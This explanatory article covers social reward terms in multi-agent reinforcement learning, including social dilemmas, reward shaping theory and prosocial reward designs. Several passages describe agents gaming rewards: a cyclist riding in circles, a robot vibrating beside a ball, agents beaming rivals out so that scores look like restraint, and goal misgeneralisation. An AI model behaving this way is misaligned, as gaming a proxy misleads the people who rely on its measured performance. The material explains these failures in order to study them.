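# Social rewards in deep reinforcement learning and how they can change what agents learn to value

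## Learning agents, rewards and games with mixed motives

A social reward is a term that a designer adds to a learning agent's reward, based on what other agents earn, do or are able to do. Researchers who train several agents in one environment use social rewards because agents that each maximise their own reward often do badly as a group. For example, they may exhaust a shared resource or leave its upkeep to one another. Some social rewards come from behavioural economics, such as inequity aversion (a penalty for earning less or more than others), and some from social psychology, such as Social Value Orientation (a target split of reward between oneself and others). With these rewards, the same learning algorithm often produces agents that cooperate. But the agents are no longer training on the task alone, and they may learn to pursue things that nobody intended.

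### How one agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without telling it which actions are right. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time.

In a simple video game, a single agent moves around a grid where apples grow. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here a small image of the squares around it, and picks an action, such as a step or a turn. When it reaches an apple, it receives a reward of 1. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The policy usually gives each action a probability, so the agent keeps trying actions it would not otherwise try.

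Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). An apple 100 steps away then counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Harm that arrives late in a game therefore has very little effect on what the agent learns.

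Many of the agents in this field learn by an actor-critic method, one of the standard families that *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) surveys. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates value, which is the return the agent can expect from its present situation. After a few steps, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the critic's value for the new situation, then subtracts the critic's value for the old one. It makes the actions that led there more probable if the result is positive, meaning that things went better than expected, and less probable if it is negative. The learning is called "deep" when a neural network with many layers computes the policy and the value estimate. Older systems relied on features that people chose by hand, whereas a deep network can learn from the raw image which patterns matter.

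### Objective, reward and learned goal

The designer's objective, the training reward and what the trained agent pursues are easy to confuse. The objective is the outcome the designer wants, such as an orchard that stays productive and feeds everyone. The training reward is a number that a program computes at every step. What the trained agent pursues is whatever its behaviour keeps steering towards when rewards, partners or surroundings change. Here, saying that an agent values something describes this pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about experience.

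The training reward can differ from the objective because someone has to turn a loose aim into a formula. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) treat rewards as proxies for the designer's intentions and warn that a poorly designed reward can lead to reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term for cases where a model finds shortcuts that score well without achieving the intended goal.

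An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game in which the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

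A social reward term can go wrong in two ways. A penalty for unequal earnings may not match what the designer means by fairness. Even with a good term, an agent might learn a habit, such as always cleaning up after the others, that served the group only because of the particular partners it trained with.

### Adding a social term

Nearly all the methods at issue share one form:

training reward = extrinsic reward + weight × social term

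The extrinsic reward is the reward the environment gives, such as +1 for eating an apple. The weight sets how much the social term counts relative to the extrinsic reward. Suppose an agent eats an apple when its social term is −4. With a weight of 0.05, its training reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so training still encourages eating the apple. With a weight of 0.5, the training reward is 1 − 2 = −1, so training discourages it.

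Notation varies between papers. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each part of the reward its own coefficient, αe + βc, while Yu and colleagues give λ to the added reward and 1 − λ to the extrinsic one. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policies are best (though it can affect how smoothly a network learns), so the best policies depend only on the ratio of the two coefficients. Readers have to convert the weights to this ratio before comparing them across papers.

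The literature calls the added part of the reward "intrinsic", which can mislead because psychologists use the word for doing something for its own sake. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that the original reward comes with the problem, and whoever writes the learning algorithm has to take it as given. An intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm, and so part of the agent. A social term is intrinsic only in this computational sense, because a designer chose to add it. It can change which behaviour is best for the agent, unless it is a form of potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

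### Games with several learners

The standard model for several agents in one environment is the Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each of N players, a set of actions and a reward function. All players act at the same time. Their joint action and chance determine the next state, and each player receives its own reward. In the games described below, each player sees only part of the state. Each player's return depends on what the others do, and because the others are learning too, its best policy keeps changing.

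In a purely cooperative game all players share one reward, and in a purely competitive one each gain is somebody else's loss. Between these lie mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The smallest well-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and with the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, which *Reciprocal and Extortive Strategies* (2018) also uses, the outcomes are these (player A's payoff comes first):

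| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, if player B cooperates, player A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested players end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Many games have several equilibria, and in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) regard equilibria in games with many players and mixed interests as a guide to good play, but not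 a definitive one.

The payoffs in the table give players two reasons to defect. Greed is the desire to earn 5 instead of 3 by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Fear is the desire to avoid being exploited by a partner who defects, and so to earn 1 instead of 0. Other social dilemmas contain only one of these motives. In Stag Hunt, where two hunters can bring down a stag only together, a player who is sure its partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too, so only fear favours defection. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, only greed favours defection. Reassuring players about their partners can therefore remove fear but not greed.

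Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness in a grid game is a property of whole policies, because no single action counts as cooperating the way a single choice does in the prisoner's dilemma. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting, whose long-run payoffs show the same pattern as those of a matrix dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma. The researcher chooses how to separate the two sets. In Gathering, a two-player game about collecting apples, Leibo and colleagues separated them by how often an agent fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival.

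Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players. Write C(k) for the average payoff of a player who cooperates while k of the others do, and D(k) for that of a player who defects while k of the others cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N−1) > D(0). In the prisoner's dilemma, 3 > 1.
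2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: C(N−1) > C(0), or 3 > 0.
3. Fear or greed, or both, favour defection. Fear means D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate (1 > 0), and greed means D(k) > C(k) when many do (5 > 3).

The definition is still current. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *OpenSocialJax*, a benchmark in which language models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 play extended versions of the two games used in most of this research.

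### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues ran both games with five agents on a two-dimensional grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares and gets a reward of +1 for each apple it collects. Agents can also fire a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss has no penalty. There are no other extrinsic rewards.

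In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard watered by a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, apples appear more slowly, and once it covers 40% of the river, they stop appearing. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the orchard and cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces go to whoever is in the orchard. Economists call this a public goods dilemma, in which one player makes a sacrifice to provide something everyone can use.

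In Harvest, agents pick apples, and each empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. With three or more neighbours, the chance is 0.05 per step, an average wait of 20 steps. It falls to 0.02 with two neighbours and to 0.005 with one, an average wait of 200 steps. With none it is zero, so a patch picked clean stays bare until the episode ends. This makes Harvest a commons dilemma. Each agent gains by picking fast, but doing so depletes a shared resource, and the group does better when its members hold back.

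A commons of this kind poses no dilemma for an agent on its own. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put a single agent into a forerunner of Harvest, and it learned a nearly optimal policy, leaving enough apples for the stock to recover. Picking too many would have reduced only its own later harvest. When other agents are present, one of them is likely to pick any apple it leaves.

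Hughes and colleagues tested whether their two games meet the definition. For Harvest, they produced cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples where they were sparse. For Cleanup, they produced free riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. They then plotted the rewards for cooperating and defecting against the number of other agents who cooperated, and the curves satisfied the conditions.

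Later papers often change a game's rules but keep its name. In the version of Cleanup used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), cleaning reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the penalty beam also removes its target for 25 steps. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) makes one version harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, even when both are for Cleanup.

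### Measuring how a group does

Perolat and colleagues introduced the usual outcome measures, and Hughes and colleagues adopted three of them. All three use extrinsic rewards only. If they also counted the social term, a group could score better merely because its designer had changed the reward formula.

Collective return is the total extrinsic reward of all agents over an episode. Some papers divide it by the number of steps or agents. It includes fines, and one hit with the beam lowers it by 51, the value of 51 apples, so a group can collect many apples and still have a low collective return.

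Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for incomes. If agent i's return over the episode is Rᵢ, then

equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If five agents earn 20 each, every difference between their returns is zero and equality is 1. If one earns 100 and the rest earn nothing, the differences add up to 800, the denominator is 1,000, and equality is 0.2, the lowest possible for five agents with no negative returns. Heavy fines can push the total return towards zero or below it, where the formula no longer gives a meaningful result.

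Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests steadily scores about 500, while a group that strips the map within the first 200 steps scores at most 200.

A single learner's return shows how well it is doing, but in a group with mixed motives each agent has its own return, and the same total can be divided very differently among them. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that when four agents in Cleanup were trained on the group's collective reward, one came to monopolise the apples while another spent most of its time removing waste.

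In training runs by Perolat and colleagues, the measures diverged widely over time. Twelve agents shared the commons game, with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps in place of a fine. At first they moved at random and collected plenty of apples. As they became better pickers, they began to exhaust the stock in every episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. The total and the sustainability score then recovered to slightly above their original levels, because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game, and with fewer pickers at any moment the apples had time to grow back. Meanwhile, a fourth measure, which Perolat and colleagues call peace and which counts the agents still in play, was falling. Someone looking only at the total and the sustainability score would have wrongly concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

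Which of these measures matters most depends on the designer's objective, and others can be added. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also tracks the return of the worst-off agent, which can be low even when the total return is high or the harvest lasts a long time.

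## Deciding whether the reward has to change

When agents do badly as a group, the designer needs to know why before adding anything to the reward. Good group behaviour may already be a Nash equilibrium that the agents fail to learn. An added reward can then help them find it without changing which policies are best. In a social dilemma, however, each agent would gain by abandoning the behaviour that is good for the group, so faster learning only brings the group to the bad outcome sooner. Removing the dilemma requires a reward that changes which policies are best, so a reward guaranteed to preserve them cannot do it.

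### A bonus that leaves the goal alone

Designers often add rewards for progress because the real reward comes too late or too rarely to learn from. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, and a football robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses that lack one particular form:

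F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before the agent acts, s′ is the state after, and γ is the agent's discount factor. The potential Φ is a score the designer gives to every state.

Suppose that in Cleanup the potential is the cleanliness of the river on a scale from 0 to 10, and γ is 0.99. An agent that raises the score from 5 to 6 receives 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94. If the river slips back to 5 at the next step, the agent receives 0.99 × 5 − 6 = −1.05. The discounted total is −0.0995. An agent that leaves the river at 5 receives −0.05 at both steps, for the same discounted total. Cleaning the river and letting it get dirty again therefore earns no more than waiting.

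The same cancellation happens along any path. Over an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ₀₊₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last one needs care, because an agent can influence the state in which an episode ends. Designers deal with this by setting the potential to zero at the end, and in a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the term to nothing. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can no longer affect that. Write Q(s, a) for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. With the bonus, this becomes

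Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The bonuses change how quickly the agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as a good initial estimate of the Q-values.

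The cancellation works only if the bonus and the learning algorithm use the same γ. In most of its experiments, *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 for the bonus and 0.95 for learning. An agent would then earn 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 each time it raised the river's score by one point and let it fall again, and nothing for waiting. The proof therefore doesn't cover those experiments, although the mismatch made a negligible difference in the scenario where the researchers checked it.

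### The guarantee in games

With several learners there is usually no single best policy to preserve, so the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011) for Markov games with any mixture of shared and conflicting interests. Each agent may have its own potential. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary one-agent problem. The bonus lowers the value of all its actions in a state by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), so its best replies don't change. This holds for every agent, so every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the shaped game, and vice versa. Devlin and Kudenko had published this part of the result earlier the same year, while Lu and colleagues' article was under review.

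Lu and colleagues also proved a necessity result. If a bonus depends on the states before and after a move but is not potential-based, there is at least one game, with some transition rule and rewards, in which adding the bonus changes the equilibrium. This does not mean that the bonus changes the equilibrium in every game.

In their proof, Lu and colleagues construct a game in which only one player's choice matters. That player can go straight to the final state or take a detour through a middle state. A potential-based bonus would add the same total to both routes, but suppose this one adds 2 more to the detour. They set the game's own reward to half that difference, here 1, for the direct route and to 0 for the detour. The direct route is then better by 1 without the bonus, but the detour is better by 1 with it.

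This does not establish what a bonus will do in a designer's particular game. Even for a single agent, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes the condition "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment has harmless bonuses that the potential-based form cannot express. A designer who uses a bonus of another form loses the general guarantee and has to check what the bonus does in that game.

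### Adding the other player's payoff

The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each player's training reward is its own payoff plus λ times the other's, where λ is the weight of the social term. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player now receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + λ |

Cooperating is better against a defector when 5λ > 1 + λ, that is, when λ > 1/4. It is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3λ > 5, that is, when λ > 2/3. In papers that use two weights adding up to 1, these thresholds correspond to weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on the other player's payoff.

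If the weight is below 1/4, defecting is still better whatever the other player does. The term has no potential-based form, but at this weight it neither helps nor does harm, because mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

When λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, the term removes fear as a reason to defect but not greed, and the game becomes Chicken. At λ = 1/2, a player receives 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 2.5 for being exploited and 1.5 for mutual defection. In each of the two equilibria without randomness, one player defects and the other cooperates. (In a third, each cooperates with probability 2/3.) In the first two, the group's total extrinsic reward is 5 out of a possible 6, up from 2 under mutual defection. However, the defector earns all of it, so equality falls from 1 to 0.5, the lowest value possible for two players with no negative returns.

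When λ is above 2/3, cooperating is better in both columns, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. At λ = 1, both players receive the sum of the two payoffs, so their interests no longer conflict.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 5.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and a weight of 0.75, which used to produce cooperation, now produces a game of Chicken. In a grid game, the temptation to defect varies with the number of apples left and what the other agents are doing, so a fixed weight may sometimes be too low.

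A potential-based term cannot have any of these effects. The game ends after one move, and the potential is zero at the end, so the term subtracts the starting potential from all four payoffs. With a starting potential of 2, the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 1, −2, 3 and −1. Defecting still earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same contrast for the case where each player receives the sum of both rewards. He accepts that this may be the right engineering decision but argues that designers must report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. His monograph also gives an example where changing the problem is plainly right. Drivers choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road whose cost equals the share of drivers using it. The second road never costs more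 than the first, so selfish drivers all take it, and each has a cost of 1. A toll equal to the congestion that each driver causes moves the equilibrium so that half of them take the first road, and the average cost, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75.

### When cooperation is already an equilibrium

The one-shot game leaves out something that most training environments have, which is a future. Suppose the same two players meet round after round, with γ = 0.99. Each cooperates as long as both cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 0.99 × 3 + …, or 300. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + 99 = 104. Neither gains by deserting the arrangement, so cooperation is an equilibrium although neither reward contains a social term. With these payoffs it remains one for any γ of at least 1/2. (If both players know which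 round is the last, the argument fails: they defect in that round whatever happened before, so the threat has no force in the round before it, and so on back to the start.)

Ordinary learning algorithms seldom reach mutual cooperation. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) reports that naive reinforcement learners typically settle on outcomes that leave everyone worse off, even in the simplest social dilemmas. This may be because an untrained partner cooperates about half the time, whatever the other player has done. Against such a partner, defecting earns an average of 3 per round and cooperating earns 1.5, so both agents learn to defect before either learns to make its cooperation depend on the other's. They then keep defecting because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

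A potential-based bonus can help here. Suppose the state records the result of the last round, and mutual cooperation has a potential of 10 and every other result has a potential of 0. A player who defects after mutual cooperation now receives 5 − 10 = −5 immediately, while one who continues to cooperate receives 3 + 9.9 − 10 = 2.9. Defecting therefore brings an immediate loss of 7.9 relative to cooperating, instead of a gain of 2. If the partner retaliates, the long-run values are 290 for cooperating and 94 for defecting. Both are 10 less than before, so the bonus makes the loss from defecting appear sooner without making it larger. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting still earns more in the long run, as it did without the bonus.

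*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) used shaping in the repeated game to help agents reach cooperation of this kind. In preliminary experiments, agents with the right shaping led adaptive opponents to cooperate stably and learned the best reply to opponents with fixed strategies. The better-known methods in the comparison achieved only one of the two.

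Shaping does not guarantee that agents will reach the better equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium after the bonus is added, because the theorem applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed potential may steer learners to a less desirable equilibrium, and proposes choosing the added reward by optimisation instead. According to *SAT-MARL*, potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the designer's choice of potential.

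Two ratios that Garrido-Merchán takes from game theory help a designer decide which case applies. The price of anarchy is the best achievable group total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the only equilibrium gives 2, so both ratios are 3. Better learning cannot close that gap, so the reward or some other rule of the game has to change. In the repeated game with γ = 0.99, the price of anarchy is still 3 but the price of stability is 1, so the group loses only by settling on the wrong equilibrium.

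A designer can partly test whether cooperation is an equilibrium in a game like Cleanup, even though nobody can list all the game's equilibria. The designer freezes a group of policies that cooperate and respond to free riders, then trains one newcomer among them on extrinsic reward alone. If the newcomer learns to do its share, and the same happens in every position in the group, the policies are close to an equilibrium, and a better learning method or a shaping bonus might be enough to reach them. If the newcomer learns to exploit the others, those particular policies are not an equilibrium, though different ones might be. The curves that Hughes and colleagues plotted for Cleanup and Harvest do not show whether such an equilibrium exists, because they compare agents that always cooperate with agents that always defect, and the fining beam would also allow agents to cooperate and punish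 those who do not.

### Converting an arbitrary bonus

Choosing a potential by hand requires knowing which states are good. It would be easier to convert any promising bonus into a safe one, and Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method intended to do this in 2015. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method protects only the first action of an episode, and that later actions may no longer be the best ones. *MARS-RA* (2026), which divides credit among cooperating robots and other embodied agents, still cites the 2015 method as a safe way to include arbitrary rewards.

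*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces a conversion that does work for most bonuses, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts all the earlier bonuses from its reward. To make up for discounting, PBIM divides a bonus received k steps before the end by γᵏ before subtracting it. The discounted bonuses therefore add up to zero over the episode, whatever the agent does.

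The proof assumes that the episode ends and that the bonus does not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Under those conditions, the deductions an agent still faces for past bonuses are fixed. Any new bonus adds an equal deduction, so the agent's current choice cannot increase its net total from bonuses. Bonuses for visiting new places meet the second condition. Empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next, generally does not, because it depends partly on future actions.

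Later in 2024, Forbes and colleagues generalised the method so that each bonus can be taken back earlier, for example 10 steps after it is given. They tested both versions in MiniGrid DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The agent also received a bonus of α/n for entering a situation for the nth time in an episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step next to the goal lowers the discounted value of the goal reward by 0.005. If the agent has already visited that square three times, the same step adds a bonus of 0.025/4, or about 0.006, so the agent gains by waiting. The table gives the results for this setting, where the bonus changed the best policy most. "Centred" means that the researchers first subtracted the bonus's running average,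 so that the agent did not receive steady gains followed by one very large loss.

| Added reward | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps before convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | did not converge |
| Bonus, never repaid | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Bonus repaid at the end | 634.7 | did not converge |
| Bonus repaid at the end, centred | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Bonus repaid after 10 steps, centred | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
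| Bonus repaid after 1 step, centred | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The agent needed the bonus here, and taking the bonus back made the final policy much better. But the version that took it back at the end without centring failed completely, even though the proof covers that version too. The proof is about which policies are best, and an agent may still fail to find them in the time it has. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus rarely changed the best policy, so there was little to fix. The agent with no bonus finished in 35.9 steps on average, compared with 37.3 for the one with the plain bonus and 36.4 for the one whose bonus was taken back at the end with centring.

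In two experiments on Cliff Walking, conversion reduced the harm done by a bonus the agent did not need. The agent must walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal, which takes 13 moves by the shortest route. The bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where a prediction network still makes large errors. In the first paper of 2024, agents with the plain bonus never reached the goal, while those with centred repayment at the end earned as much as agents without a bonus. The plain bonus did less harm in the second paper, but agents with it still took about 4,000 episodes to reach returns similar to the others', and their final route was too long. Agents without a bonus found the shortest route in about 500 episodes. Of the six converted versions, only the two with repayment after one step matched the agents without a bonus in all ten runs.

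The conversions had a worse problem in long episodes. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents depend on exploration bonuses. When the bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the agents never scored a point. The amount subtracted grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and this final penalty swamped everything else the agents might have learned. Subtracting the bonuses earlier also did worse than using the plain bonus. A method by Behboudian and colleagues that fades the bonus to zero during training did worse too. Its scores fell as the bonus neared zero, halfway through training, and never recovered.

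The 2025 paper therefore introduced a conversion without repayment, called action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). The agent estimates its expected extrinsic return and expected bonus return separately. When an action is worse than the current policy by extrinsic return, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall. When an action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary, so that it does not count against the action. If neither correction is needed, the bonus stays the same. ADOPS can be used even when episodes never end or the bonus depends on future actions. Its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. All the versions that Forbes and colleagues tested scored higher on average than the plain bonus. The difference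 was statistically significant for one version, which phases in the corrections as the estimates improve (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

### What conversion would cost a social term

Many social terms meet the condition for repayment, because what the other agents earned at this step, or have earned so far, does not depend on what the agent will do later. The argument about debt also applies to games if the other agents' policies stay fixed, and Forbes and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the settings their method covers. A designer could therefore convert such a term without changing the game's equilibria.

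In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that would defeat the purpose. The first step is also the last, so the agent loses the social term as soon as it receives it, and the payoffs return to 5, 3, 1 and 0. In Cleanup, an agent might receive a bonus whenever the others eat apples that its cleaning made possible. By the end of the episode it would have lost all of that bonus, while the free riders kept their apples, so if free riding was the best reply before, it still is. The agent might clean for a while early in training, before it has learned about the later loss, but further training would tend to remove the habit.

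ADOPS would cancel the social motive more directly. Suppose cleaning earns an agent 2 less extrinsic return than picking apples, and the social term adds 3 for cleaning. ADOPS would cut the 3 to slightly less than 2, because it is designed to prevent a bonus from making an extrinsically worse action look better. But in a social dilemma, the designer added the social term to make such an action look better. ADOPS also relies on estimates of extrinsic return, which in a game shift whenever the other agents change their policies, and its single-agent proof does not cover this.

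Even where conversion made sense, it would require large penalties. With γ = 0.99 and the 1,000-step episodes of Cleanup and Harvest, cancelling a bonus of 1 received at the first step would take a penalty of about 22,900 at the last. A bonus of 1 at every step would lead to a final penalty of about 2.3 million, in games where an apple is worth 1. Cancelling each bonus after 10 steps would take a penalty of only 1.11, but the agent would have less time to benefit from the hint before learning that it brings no net gain.

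A converted social term is therefore worth considering only where cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents need help finding it. Fading the term out is a rough test of this. The designer trains the agents with the social term, gradually lowers its weight to zero, and then continues training for a long time on extrinsic reward alone. If cooperation lasts, the agents have probably found an equilibrium of the original game and needed the term only to get there. If it collapses, the cooperation may have depended on the changed reward. In that case, the designer has to keep the social term at a weight high enough to matter, or change something else, such as how the agents learn about one another or what contracts they can make. A collapse can also have a cause unrelated to any social dilemma, as happened with the fading bonus in single-agent Montezuma's Revenge, so the newcomer test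 is a useful check on the result.

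## Social terms based on what other agents earn

When agents can earn more by free riding, the designer needs a reward term that changes which policies are best. Three well-known designs use the other agents' rewards, which a simulator can pass to every learner. One adds those rewards to the agent's own. Inequity aversion penalises differences between the agents' rewards, and Social Value Orientation (SVO) penalises departures from a target split. Each has led selfish learners to cooperate in at least one game, but agents can also score well on each in ways the designer did not intend, such as leaving all the work to one member of the group.

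### Adding up rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave each agent the reward

(1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward

Here s is the agent's level of prosociality, from 0 (selfish) through 0.5 (both rewards count equally) to 1 (selfless). The partner's reward has a weight of s/(1 − s) relative to the agent's own.

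They studied Stag Hunts, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium but a risky one. Suppose two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2. If a selfish agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, it earns 2p − 2(1 − p) on average from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 0.75. For an agent with prosociality s, the threshold is 0.75 × (1 − s), or 0.375 at s = 0.5. The threshold falls because a prosocial agent also counts the loss its partner would take by hunting alone.

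Whenever one agent hunts, the other has more reason to expect it to hunt next time. A lower threshold therefore widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this holds whichever agent becomes more prosocial, and that enough prosociality in either one makes joint hunting the only stable end point of learning. In this example, that requires s = 1, where the threshold reaches zero. Changing one agent can be enough because both players prefer the same equilibrium, so a selfish partner gains by following. In a prisoner's dilemma, the selfish partner would gain by exploiting the prosocial agent.

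In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Larger groups were harder to influence. When five agents each played only with a central agent, making the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance that all would hunt, but when all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, where effort reduces a player's own reward and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit, the group coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

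Whether making only one agent prosocial helped also depended on the game. In one grid game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points. One prosocial agent helped because agents moving at random often picked mature plants by accident and so discovered the benefit. In a grid version of Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chased the nearest agent, which tended to run into it alone early in training, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away.

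Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly kept s at 0.5 or below. Up to that level, an agent gives up some of its own reward only when doing so raises the pair's total. At s = 0.75, it would give up 2 points for its partner to gain 1.

### The lazy agent problem

If every agent's reward is the group's total, an apple is worth the same to an agent whoever eats it. This removes the conflict of interests but makes learning noisier, because most of the rewards an agent receives have nothing to do with its own actions. Some agents may learn to do very little, since they receive rewards from other agents' work anyway, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues add that these spurious rewards grow with the number of agents, and that agents trained on a group reward become fitted to the behaviour of their particular partners.

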